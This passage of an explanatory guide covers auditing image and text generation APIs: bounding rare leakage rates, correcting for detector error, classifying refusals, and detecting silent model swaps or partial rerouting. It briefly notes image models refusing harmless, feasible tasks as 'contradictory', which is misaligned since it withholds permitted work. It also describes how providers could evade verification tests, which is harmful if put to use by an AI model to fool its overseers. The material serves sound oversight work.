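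If no image shows the concept, the trade-off is the same as in stratified sampling. The auditor gets an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate for suspicious prompts, but the bound on the average rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%, because only 1,500 requests came from the other 99% of the population.

The correction can also go badly wrong. If the auditor spent 99% of the requests on suspicious prompts, a single leak among the remaining 30 would count as 99 leaks and raise the estimate by 3.3 percentage points. With so few requests, the auditor would probably miss such a leak and report a rate far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models. If the altered sampling rarely reaches a kind of failure that the original model produces, the estimate can become extremely unstable or collapse.

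Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's outputs instead of its prompts. They alter a language model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary repeated sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method needs the model's weights, so API customers can't use it.

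*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that requires only API access, a score for how close each output comes to the bad behavior, and a way to generate random prompts from an exact distribution. The auditor sends a first batch of prompts and sets a cutoff that keeps, for example, the highest-scoring 10%. The auditor then makes small random changes to those prompts to produce a new batch and drops any that score below the cutoff. The process repeats with a higher cutoff each time. If three rounds each keep 10%, and 20% of the last batch produces the full behavior, the behavior's estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%.

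Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often prompts cause language models to produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The method suits answer length because length increases gradually. Images might also approach the painter's style gradually, but a filter would interrupt that progression because the auditor can't score a withheld image. Another weakness is the population of prompts, which are strings of tokens derived from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

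### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues instead use a small sample from a large collection of prompts to predict how often the worst prompt in the collection leaks. A sample of 1,000 prompts may include none that leaks often, but the few that leak most may show how fast the highest leak rate grows as people send more prompts.

To forecast the highest leak probability among n prompts, the researchers first measure the leak probability q of every prompt in the sample and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotting each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to a share of 1/n. The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods from data on ordinary years.

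In this invented example, the auditor measures the first two rows in a sample of 1,000 prompts, and the line supplies the rest:

| Number of prompts | Leak probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

As powers of ten, the values have exponents of −4, −3, −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27. Each exponent is three-quarters of the one before, and the method assumes this ratio will stay constant.

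Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude language models with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler curve fitted to the whole sample had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

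An error of that size matters a great deal for a worst-case claim. If the forecast for the worst prompt is 0.1% and the true value is 50 times higher, the prompt produces the concept 5% of the time. A company can use the forecast as a warning that its margin is thin, but not as a substitute for a confidence bound.

In most of these tests, the researchers also read the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model, a shortcut that image APIs don't offer. Angell and colleagues criticize using this probability as a stand-in for the real risk, because a model can give the same harmful information in many other words.

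In a smaller experiment, closer to what an image auditor could do, Jones and colleagues counted the harmful answers among 100 samples per prompt, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced any. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But the task was easier, because counting 100 answers can't register a probability between zero and 1%, which made the range of values to forecast much narrower.

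Generating 100 images from each of 1,000 prompts through an image API would cost about $3,360. Looking for prompts that produce the concept only 0.1% of the time takes around 3,000 images per prompt, or about $100,000 in total. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts that early results show are unlikely to be among the worst.

Picking the worst prompts from noisy counts introduces another error, because it favors prompts that leaked often by chance. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have the same leak probability, 0.5%. With 100 images each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one prompt leaks four or more times, so the worst prompt appears to leak at 4% or more, at least eight times its true rate. An auditor who fits a line to the ten highest counts would mostly be extrapolating from chance variation. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the ten prompts from one set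 of images and measuring their leak probabilities on a new set.

An auditor also can't use this method to forecast anything until at least ten prompts have each leaked at least once, and those leaks would already disprove the company's claim that the style never appears. In the painter's audit, every measured leak probability is zero, so every score is minus infinity and there is no line to fit.

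A forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the sample, so it can't predict the leak probability of a new kind of wording. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their prompts in response to the model, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample.

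## Deciding whether an image contains the concept

The calculations so far have assumed a perfect detector. A real one flags only a share s of the images that contain the concept (its *sensitivity*) and leaves unflagged only a share c of the images that don't (its *specificity*). Misses loosen an upper bound slightly, while false alarms can make a low bound unreachable.

### Missed images

If a request leaks with probability p and the detector notices a leak with probability s, the chance of a detected leak is p × s. The zero-failure formula bounds that product, so dividing by s gives a bound on the leakage rate:

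upper bound ≈ 3/(n × s)

Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 independent requests for the painter's style, and a detector with 80% sensitivity flags none of the images. The bound is 0.125%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect detector. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,744 requests in total and add about $25 to the cost.

Veterinarians use the same reasoning to show that a country's livestock are free of a disease. They choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest infection rate that the survey must be able to detect, and calculate the sample size as:

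n = ln α / ln(1 − design prevalence × s)

Calistri, De Clercq and colleagues (2020), in *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, apply this to a viral disease of cattle. The survey needs 106 herds to detect the disease with 95% confidence at a design prevalence of 3.5% of herds, using a blood test with 80% sensitivity. That sensitivity was uncertain. Experiments had put it at 83%, a preliminary field study in Bulgaria at 59%, and later field trials at 75–80%. If 59% were right, 106 herds testing negative would give only 89% confidence, and the survey would need 144.

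An image auditor also has to measure s, by running the detector on images that people have labeled. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) argue in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that treating such measurements as exact understates the uncertainty. A simple remedy is to split the permitted 5% error equally between two bounds. The auditor divides a 97.5% upper bound on the rate of detected leaks by a 97.5% lower bound on s. The table shows the results for 3,000 requests with no detections, when the detector found 80% of the labeled examples.

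| Labeled images with the concept | Found by the detector | Lower bound on s | Upper bound on the leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% | 0.22% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% | 0.19% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% | 0.16% |

A few hundred labeled images are therefore enough, provided that they resemble the leaks the service would actually produce.

### False alarms

A detector with 99% specificity flags about 30 of 3,000 images that don't contain the concept. If the true leakage rate were 0.1%, three images would contain the concept, and the detector would catch two or three of them. The expected number of flagged images would rise from 30 to about 32, but chance alone typically moves the count by five or six.

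The share of alarms that are real is s × p / (s × p + (1 − c)(1 − p)), a formula that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests. In this example the share is about 7%, so about 13 of every 14 alarms are false.

Disease surveys can allow for false alarms without checking each one. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that sets a cut-point, the largest number of positive tests at which a herd can still be declared free of disease. For 3,000 images, s = 80% and c = 99%, an auditor could conclude that the leakage rate is below 1% if the detector raised at most 41 alarms. A service that never leaked would pass this test about 98% of the time.

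For a threshold of 0.1%, the cut-point drops to 22 alarms. A service that never leaked would average 30 false alarms, so it would pass only about 8% of the time. *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation* reports a similar limit. With a design prevalence of 1% and the lowest plausible sensitivity, the researchers could calculate the number of birds to sample only by assuming perfect specificity.

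Choosing the right cut-point also requires an accurate estimate of specificity. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* warns that if surveyors underestimate specificity, they will set the cut-point too high, dismiss real infections as false positives, and possibly declare an infected region free of infection.

An image auditor can solve this more easily by looking at the flagged pictures. Reviewing 30 alarms at five seconds each takes two and a half minutes. If the reviewers judge all of them to be false alarms, the bound returns to 3/(n × s), where s is now the combined sensitivity of the detector and reviewers. If the detector flags 80% of leaks and the reviewers recognize 95% of those, s is 76% and the bound is 0.13%.

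### Correcting a rate for both kinds of error

When there are too many alarms to review, the auditor can estimate the true rate from the alarm rate, a. Alarms come from detected leaks and from false alarms on the other images:

a = s × p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in this way:

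p = (a + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

Suppose the detector flags 54 of 3,000 images, or 1.8%. With s = 80% and c = 99%, the estimate is (0.018 − 0.01)/0.79, or 1.0%. That corresponds to about 30 real leaks, of which the detector flagged about 24. The other 30 or so flagged images are false alarms.

If the detector flags only 18 images, the estimate is −0.5%. A rate can't be negative, so either chance produced unusually few false alarms or the detector's specificity is above 99%. When the concept never appears, chance alone makes the estimate negative about half the time.

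The usual standard error of the estimate is the square root of this variance:

[a(1 − a)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labeled images with and without the concept. When leaks are rare, p² is tiny, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters and uncertainty about specificity dominates. In the example with 54 alarms, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points if s and c were known exactly. If the auditor had measured each on 200 images, the standard error would be 0.9 points, nearly as large as the estimate.

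Edwards and colleagues' example shows the same problem. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV and accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI-generated recommendations, estimated the specificity for one catalog from three labeled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

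Labeling more images reduces this uncertainty, but far too slowly for rare leaks. Reducing the standard error from this source to 0.05 percentage points, about the level needed to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero, would require about 63,000 labeled images without the concept. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends labeling a small pilot set, then dividing the remaining labels according to which kind of error adds more uncertainty. For a rare concept, that means using nearly all of them on images without it. An auditor who reviews every alarm should instead label mostly images with the concept, because the bound then depends on sensitivity rather than specificity.

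The auditor also can't safely use error rates measured on another model's output. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one language model to grade two others on biology questions. The quantity s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. The correction divides by this quantity, so when it is low, small calibration errors cause large errors in the corrected estimate. In one comparison, using a shared calibration for the two models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

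### How Sony AI chose its detector

To choose a detector for the Sony AI test, Hoag and colleagues compared 14 open vision-language models on 14,809 labeled images. Of these, 5,928 came from web searches limited to pages dated before 2022, to avoid AI-generated pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated the other 8,881. People checked whether each image contained its intended subject, and found that 6,885 did and 7,924 did not.

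The researchers chose Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which had the highest accuracy (67.7%) and F1 score (71.3%). F1 combines sensitivity with the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Answering "no" every time would have been 53.5% accurate.

The two scores and the image counts imply a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 52%. A detector with that specificity would flag about 1,450 of 3,000 clean images, and an auditor would spend two hours reviewing them. Reviewing all 3,000 would take only about four hours and would avoid the detector's 14% miss rate.

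The detector's specificity is probably higher than 52% in practice. The detector looked for any recognizable IP, but the labels recorded only whether the intended subject was present. If an image meant to show Batman showed Superman instead, correctly flagging it counted as an error. The audit results also rule out such a low specificity for some images. When prompts listed a celebrity's features as keywords, the detector flagged only 1% of FLUX.1-dev's images, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged half of all clean images.

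Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with 86% and 52% would give negative rates for all three open models in the test, including −38% for FLUX.1-dev. The labeled images therefore can't be used to correct the audit's results, and Hoag and colleagues had no human labels for the audited images. A detector like this can reveal large differences, such as those between direct and indirect prompts to the same service, but without human review, its alarms can't support a claim that a concept appears in fewer than one image in 1,000.

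The detector's misses remain even after review. Hoag and colleagues point out that the detector is likely to recognize famous subjects more reliably than obscure ones, so a count of zero is weaker evidence of absence for a little-known painter than for a superhero.

An auditor interested in one subject could count only alarms in which the detector names that subject. Qwen3-VL gave the right name for 89.6% of the single-subject images it correctly flagged. This restriction would remove many irrelevant alarms but reduce sensitivity from 86% to roughly 77%.

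### Unclear images and unclear boundaries

Sensitivity depends on how easy the concept is to recognize in the images. Hoag and colleagues designed the prompts for their labeled images to produce "unambiguous" pictures of each subject. An audit may contain leaks that are harder to recognize, such as a character in a different costume, a small face in a crowd or a blurred logo.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of clear examples and 30% of partial ones. On a labeled set with 90% clear and 10% partial examples, its sensitivity is 84%, and 3,000 requests without a detection give an upper bound of 0.12%. If 80% of the real leaks are partial, its sensitivity to them is only 42%, and the correct bound is 0.24%.

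The company's filter on finished pictures tends to block obvious examples of the concept, so the examples that reach the auditor are disproportionately difficult to detect. If the auditor's detector resembles the company's filter, both may miss the same pictures. The labeled set used to measure the detector's sensitivity should therefore include cropped, altered and low-quality examples, and the auditor should report sensitivity for them separately.

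No fact settles whether a picture with thick brushstrokes and swirling skies is "in the style of" a painter or merely similar, or how closely a face must resemble someone's to count as their likeness. This is a deeper problem than an inaccurate test, since even when a test for a virus is wrong, the cow either carries the virus or doesn't. Hoag and colleagues call their task subjective and leave the boundary of "recognizable" to future work.

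The choice of judge can change the result substantially. In Dai and colleagues' study of stereotypes, Qwen3-VL detected the stereotype in 52% of pictures from neutral prompts, while GPT-5.4 detected it in 37% of the same pictures. Across all prompts, the two models' labels matched for 77% of pictures. In most of the mismatches, Qwen3-VL detected one of the two attributes and GPT-5.4 detected neither.

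People also disagree more about attributes that are hard to see. Dai and colleagues had twelve people rate 300 of the pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, raters scored 0.65 for stereotypes about gender and 0.37 for those about disability, though the disability figure comes from only nine pictures. A leakage rate for a style is therefore meaningful only with stated criteria, and different reasonable criteria can give different rates.

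### A review procedure

The auditor should write the criteria before generating any test images. For the painter's style, they might list several features of the work and say how many must appear together, with example pictures that meet the criteria and others that don't. The criteria should also cover awkward cases, such as a parody or a room with a copy of the painter's work in the background.

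Two people should then judge the images without seeing each other's answers or the detector's. In the study of AI recommendations, human labelers saw the automatic judge's verdict on their form, and the study acknowledges that this pulls their labels toward it. Mixing flagged and unflagged images in random order also prevents raters from guessing the detector's verdict. An auditor who plans to exclude unreliable raters should fix the rule in advance. Dai and colleagues dropped a thirteenth rater whose scores correlated with the others' at about 0.3, below their preset minimum of 0.40.

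A third person can settle disagreements, but the auditor should publish the original votes. Suppose both raters reject 2,997 of 3,000 images and disagree on whether the other three contain the style. Before allowing for misses, the bound is 0.1% if an image needs two votes to count as a leak and 0.26% if it needs one. Publishing both bounds shows how much the result depends on what the raters count as the style.

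The raters should review every alarm and a random sample of the images that the detector didn't flag. A sample of a few hundred can catch a detector that fails badly, but it can't show that rare leaks are absent. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a formula for the sample size. To show with 95% confidence that a detector missed fewer than m images among N unflagged ones, raters must check about 3N/m randomly chosen images and find them all clean. For 2,970 unflagged images, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the detector missed fewer than 30. On its own, that limits the leakage rate to about 1%, the same limit that 300 requests would have given without a detector.

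The better way to measure sensitivity is to plant examples known to contain the concept. *CleanScore* (2026), which checks whether language models have an unfair advantage on published tests, similarly adds an artificial advantage to real data and counts how often the audit detects it. With 100 groups of related questions, the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, so finding no advantage would have been little evidence that none existed.

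An image auditor could mix 200 pictures in the painter's style, including partial and degraded ones, into the sampled images that go to the detector. The raters then judge the planted pictures that the detector flags along with the sampled images it flags. The share of planted pictures that the detector flags and the raters confirm is the combined sensitivity, s, to use in the bound. Two raters would need about an hour and twenty minutes in total to judge 30 flagged sampled images, 300 unflagged images and about 160 flagged planted pictures at five seconds per picture.

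The planted pictures could come from another model that reproduces the style. They must be independent of any examples used to adjust the detector, and the auditor has to remove them before counting leaks.

### Labeling refusals, errors and substitutes

The auditor must also classify requests that return no image. Hoag and colleagues relied on error codes. Most of the services they tested had a code for filtered content, but Nano Banana didn't. After trying prompts by hand, the researchers found that it returned the code UNKNOWN for prompts that other services refused, so they counted that code as a refusal. They re-sent requests that ended in other errors, such as rate limits. Even a clear filter code didn't show whether the service had refused because of intellectual property or something else in the prompt.

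A generic error can also be a refusal. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 5,940 combinations of a picture and an editing instruction to each of four image-editing systems. They retried requests up to three times after temporary errors, which eliminated every error from the Google and OpenAI services. Alibaba's Qwen service never explicitly refused a request, but 404 errors persisted for 1.7% of requests with safe pictures and 11.8% of requests with unsafe ones. The open model the service was based on produced no errors when the researchers ran it themselves.

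The difference in error rates between safe and unsafe pictures strongly suggests that the service was blocking content. An auditor who discarded these errors as technical faults would report a refusal rate of zero for unsafe pictures instead of about 12%. An auditor can detect such hidden refusals by sending harmless requests of similar length at the same times and comparing the error rates.

An error code can also give the wrong reason for a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek labeled some refusals `invalid_request_error`, although the requests were correctly formatted. The real reason appeared in the error message, "Content Exists Risk", so the auditor should save the whole reply, not just the code.

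Conversely, a missing image doesn't always mean a filter blocked it. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) tested image models on harmless tasks such as drawing colored squares in a specified arrangement. Google's models failed to return an image 62 times. In 48 cases they returned text instead, typically a claim that the instructions were contradictory or too complex, although every task was possible. The other 14 replies were empty.

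Refusal rates can also differ between models and subjects. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. It returned none for 44% of prompts about race and 19% of those about professions, so the mix of subjects in its images differed from the mix in the prompts. Dai and colleagues recommend reporting refusals for each category and not filling in the missing results.

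A service may also return a safer picture than the one requested. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) classifies a language model's replies by whether they provide none of what the user asked for, an alternative, part of it or all of it. An image auditor could adapt these labels:

| What comes back | How to record it |
|---|---|
| An error code or message that cites content rules | Refusal |
| Text without an image | Refusal if the text declines the request; otherwise note the stated reason |
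| An empty reply or generic error | Send again up to three times; if it persists, "no image, cause unknown" |
| A picture of something else, or in a generic style | Image without the concept, marked "substitute" |
| A picture with some of the concept's features | Send to the raters |

When some failures are unexplained, the auditor can report the refusal rate as a range. If 1,500 of 3,000 requests end in clear refusals and another 150 fail without explanation, the refusal rate is between 50% and 55%, depending on how many of those 150 were refusals. If no image contains the concept, the unexplained failures barely affect the upper bound on the leakage rate. The bound is 0.1% if they count as completed requests and 0.105% if the auditor excludes them, before allowing for the detector's misses.

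## Testing whether the service still runs the audited model

Even a perfect audit describes a service only as it was during the test. The company may later make a *silent update*, changing the model, filters or settings behind the API without telling users. An auditor's 3,000 clean images may then be poor evidence of what customers get.

### The cost of re-measuring a rare rate

One way to look for a change is to repeat the audit and compare the two leakage rates. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each sample needs about this many images:

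n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 gives a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 gives 80% power.

| Change in the rate | Images in each sample | Cost of both samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.03% | 78,500 | $5,275 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 7,800 | $526 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,060 | $71 |
| 10% to 30% | 59 | $4 |

If the leakage rate tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, an auditor would need 7,800 images from before the change and another 7,800 from after it to have a good chance of noticing. Detecting a tripling from 10% to 30% in a more common trait would take 59 images from each period.

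Detecting a change is even harder when the first audit found nothing. Suppose an auditor gets 3,000 clean images, then repeats the test with 3,000 more. If the service hasn't changed, any leak is equally likely to fall in either sample, so the second sample needs at least five leaks before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (0.5⁵ is about 3%). If the rate has risen from zero to 0.1%, the chance of finding five or more is only about 18%.

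### Comparing whole distributions

Every image has a certain sharpness, color balance and fine pixel texture, whether or not it shows the painter's style. A test that compares these properties can therefore use information from every image, not just the rare ones that show the style.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) take this approach with text in *You've Changed*. They had language models write fictional reviews and news stories, scored each text on features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and compared the scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test plots the share of texts in each sample that score below each value, then measures the largest gap between the two curves. Even simple features were enough to tell models apart.

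An image auditor could do the same with the detector's score for the painter's style. With 200 independent images in each sample, a gap of about 14 percentage points would be significant at the 5% level. The comparison could detect drift toward the style before any image counts as a leak. An auditor who compares several features needs the Bonferroni correction, just as when testing several artists.

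### FARE: learning one generator's traces

*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) describes a program trained to recognize one image generator's output from traces in the pixels. It is meant to catch a company that passes certification with one model and later switches to a cheaper one. The auditor doesn't need the audited model's weights, or images from any other generator.

In the first step, enrolment, the company and the auditor agree on a contract that specifies the model version and generation settings, and the auditor collects images made under it. Yao and Juarez used 100,000 images for training and another 10,000 to set the threshold. They assume the company is honest at this stage.

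The program cuts each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 256-by-256 image gives 64 patches. Its first layer predicts each pixel from its neighbors and passes on only the prediction error, which suppresses the picture's content and leaves faint, noise-like traces of how the model made the picture. The remaining layers score each patch, and a higher score means the patch looks less like the certified model's output.

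A program trained only on certified images has no examples of what to reject, so Yao and Juarez make some from the certified images. They slightly alter some patches in whatever way makes the current program most confident that they are genuine. They also blur, compress, crop or add noise to whole images, and label both the altered patches and the altered images as foreign. Without these two kinds of example, the program detected 10% or less of substituted images.

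An image's score is the average of its ten highest patch scores. Averaging all the patches could dilute a trace that appears in only a few places, while using the highest score alone would depend too much on one noisy patch. To allow 1% false alarms, the auditor scores the 10,000 images set aside for calibration and sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. After deployment, the auditor counts any image above the threshold as foreign.

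| What the company changed | Single images detected, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| One of 12 face generators, replaced by another | 99.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, replaced by other models, mostly diffusion models | 99.5% |
| StyleGAN, replaced by a differently trained version | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, replaced by another version | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, weights compressed to 4 bits | 98.3% |
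| Stable Diffusion 2.1, weights compressed to 6 bits | 86.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 5 denoising steps instead of 20 | 98.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 denoising steps instead of 20 | 80.9% |

None of the six existing methods that Yao and Juarez adapted for comparison had an average detection rate above 19% in any of the first four situations. FARE's lowest detection rate for a swapped Stable Diffusion version was 86%, when version 1.5 replaced 1.4. Modest cuts in computation are harder to detect. Reducing the denoising steps from 20 to 10 lowered the estimated energy use per image by 42%, and FARE missed about one in five of these images.

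Stricter limits on false alarms make single images much less useful. These are the detection rates for swapped Stable Diffusion versions:

| Images per check | 1% false alarms | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 85.5% | 62.4% |
| 5, scores averaged | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 10, scores averaged | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Testing images in batches of five recovers nearly all the lost power, but Yao and Juarez tested batches only on swapped models, so the gain may be smaller when the service compresses the model or runs fewer steps. The threshold is also uncertain because, at a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it depends on the ten highest scores among 10,000 calibration images. The true rate for single images could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%.

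At the Nano Banana 2.1 price, enrolment with 110,000 images would cost about $3,700. A smaller training set may be enough. For the face generators, 1,000 training images worked almost as well as 100,000, and for Stable Diffusion versions, 10,000 came close. Enrolment with 10,000 training images and another 10,000 for calibration would cost about $670. Each later check on five images would cost 17 cents.

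A company could try to disguise the substitute's images. Attackers who knew every detail of the detector but could barely change how each image looked got at most 0.7% of the detected images accepted. When Yao and Juarez removed that restriction in the test with StyleGAN versions, the figure rose to 78%.

All these results come from open models. Yao and Juarez did not test a commercial API, because a company can change the model behind its API without giving outsiders a version label they can verify. An outsider could still save the images the API returns during the audit as a reference, and later test whether new images match them.

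### Prompts that identify a model

Another approach is to find a prompt that one model handles oddly. In Guo, Zhang and colleagues' *VerifyPrompt* (2024), a search program adds five characters to an ordinary prompt such as "A photo of a cat". With the right characters, the target model draws an excavator while other models still draw a cat. A customer can check a reseller's claim to offer the target model by sending the prompt and seeing which picture comes back.

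The 2024 version of this method needed the weights of several reference models. The revised version needs only the official API and finds a suitable prompt in roughly 120 to 280 queries on average. To decide whether a service matches the official model, the customer scores how well the service's images fit the original prompt and checks whether the average score is within three standard deviations of the official model's. Accuracy was at least 90% for all four target models, including 92% for DALL-E 3.

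These prompts look strange, so a dishonest provider could recognize them and send them to the genuine model. In a small test by Guo and colleagues, a simple check for improbable wording flagged all ten verification prompts and one of ten ordinary prompts.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, instead look for prompts on the border between two concepts. When they gradually changed a prompt's internal representation from "corgi" to "bagel", every model had a range where it sometimes drew one and sometimes the other, but this range differed between models. A prompt inside one model's uncertain range may therefore give consistent results on the others.

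Only someone with the model's weights can build such a prompt this way. The owner first adds characters to an ordinary prompt until the picture shows something else, which gives one prompt on each side of the border. The owner then searches between the two to find a point very close to the border, and adjusts the added characters to bring the prompt as close to that point as possible. This took about 160 seconds per prompt on one graphics card.

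The user can test the service without the model's weights by generating ten images and having a vision-language model judge what share, r, no longer match the original prompt. The score |2r − 1| is 0 if half the images match and 1 if all or none do. The service passes if its score is no higher than the one the owner measured on the genuine model.

This procedure was 100% accurate on four of five open models and 80% accurate on the fifth, Stable Diffusion 2.1. However, the test was small, and the pass rule can easily reject the genuine model. If that model's images split evenly in the long run, and the owner happened to get exactly five of each, the genuine model would fail 75% of the time, because a new set of ten usually doesn't split exactly evenly. Zhao and colleagues saw no such failures, but an auditor should set the threshold from many sets of ten images instead of one.

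VerifyPrompt is the more practical design for monitoring a company's own API because the auditor can build the prompts from the service during the audit and send them again later. But it may miss small updates. It distinguished Stable Diffusion 2.1 from an altered version 73% of the time after 3,000 steps of further training, and 93% of the time after 10,000 steps.

### What monitoring of text APIs has achieved

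Researchers have worked longer on detecting changes in language models, and their cheapest method also uses borderline inputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, which uses prompts that leave two words almost exactly tied as the model's most likely output. At temperature zero, which removes nearly all deliberate randomness, such a prompt sometimes returns one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which only one word appears.

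An auditor can find these prompts without the model's weights by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. The auditor then samples each one 50 times as a baseline. A later check sends five of the kept prompts three times each, for a total of 15 requests. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one usable prompt for 78% of them.

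In controlled tests on altered open models, B3IT scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. Hourly checks at that level would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that also used only the API's output would cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched an entry in the provider's public changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to another.

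*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares an API with a trusted local copy of an open-weight model. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API once and to the local copy 100 times. For each prompt, a scoring formula ranks the API's reply among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely, so ranks clustered at either end are evidence that the models differ.

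Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. For models compressed to 4 bits, the average power was between 39% and 64%. For 8-bit versions, it was 13% for one model and 5% for two others, which is no better than chance because the test has a 5% false-alarm rate.

### When only some requests go to another model

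A provider can save money by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. This can also happen by accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Partial rerouting weakens any test that compares averages. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the audited model's images and 30% of a substitute's. Detecting a complete swap takes 59 images in each sample. If only a tenth of requests go to the substitute, the trait's frequency rises from 10% to 12%, and the auditor needs about 3,800 images in each sample. In general, dividing the rerouted share by ten multiplies the required sample size by roughly 100.

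It is often more efficient to look for individual outputs that the claimed model would be unlikely to produce. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores each response by how improbable it is under the claimed language model, compared with that model's typical responses. Honest providers may use different temperatures or default instructions, which tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method first finds the temperature that best centers them. It then counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable.

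The auditor sets the alarm level by running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, simulating audits of each, and taking the highest 95th percentile among them. On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows the power when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and responses were limited to 30 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% rerouted, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests | 25%, 200 requests |
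|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B | 9% | 33% | 62% | 73% |
| Smaller model of the same family | 29% | 83% | 98% | 100% |
| Unrelated model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics card. When Mei and colleagues gave the rank-based test the same allowance for legitimate variation, it had no power against 10% rerouting with 200 requests. Their own method also had little power when the previous release ran on its developer's platform and wrote longer responses, reaching at most 7% even with 400 requests and a quarter of them rerouted.

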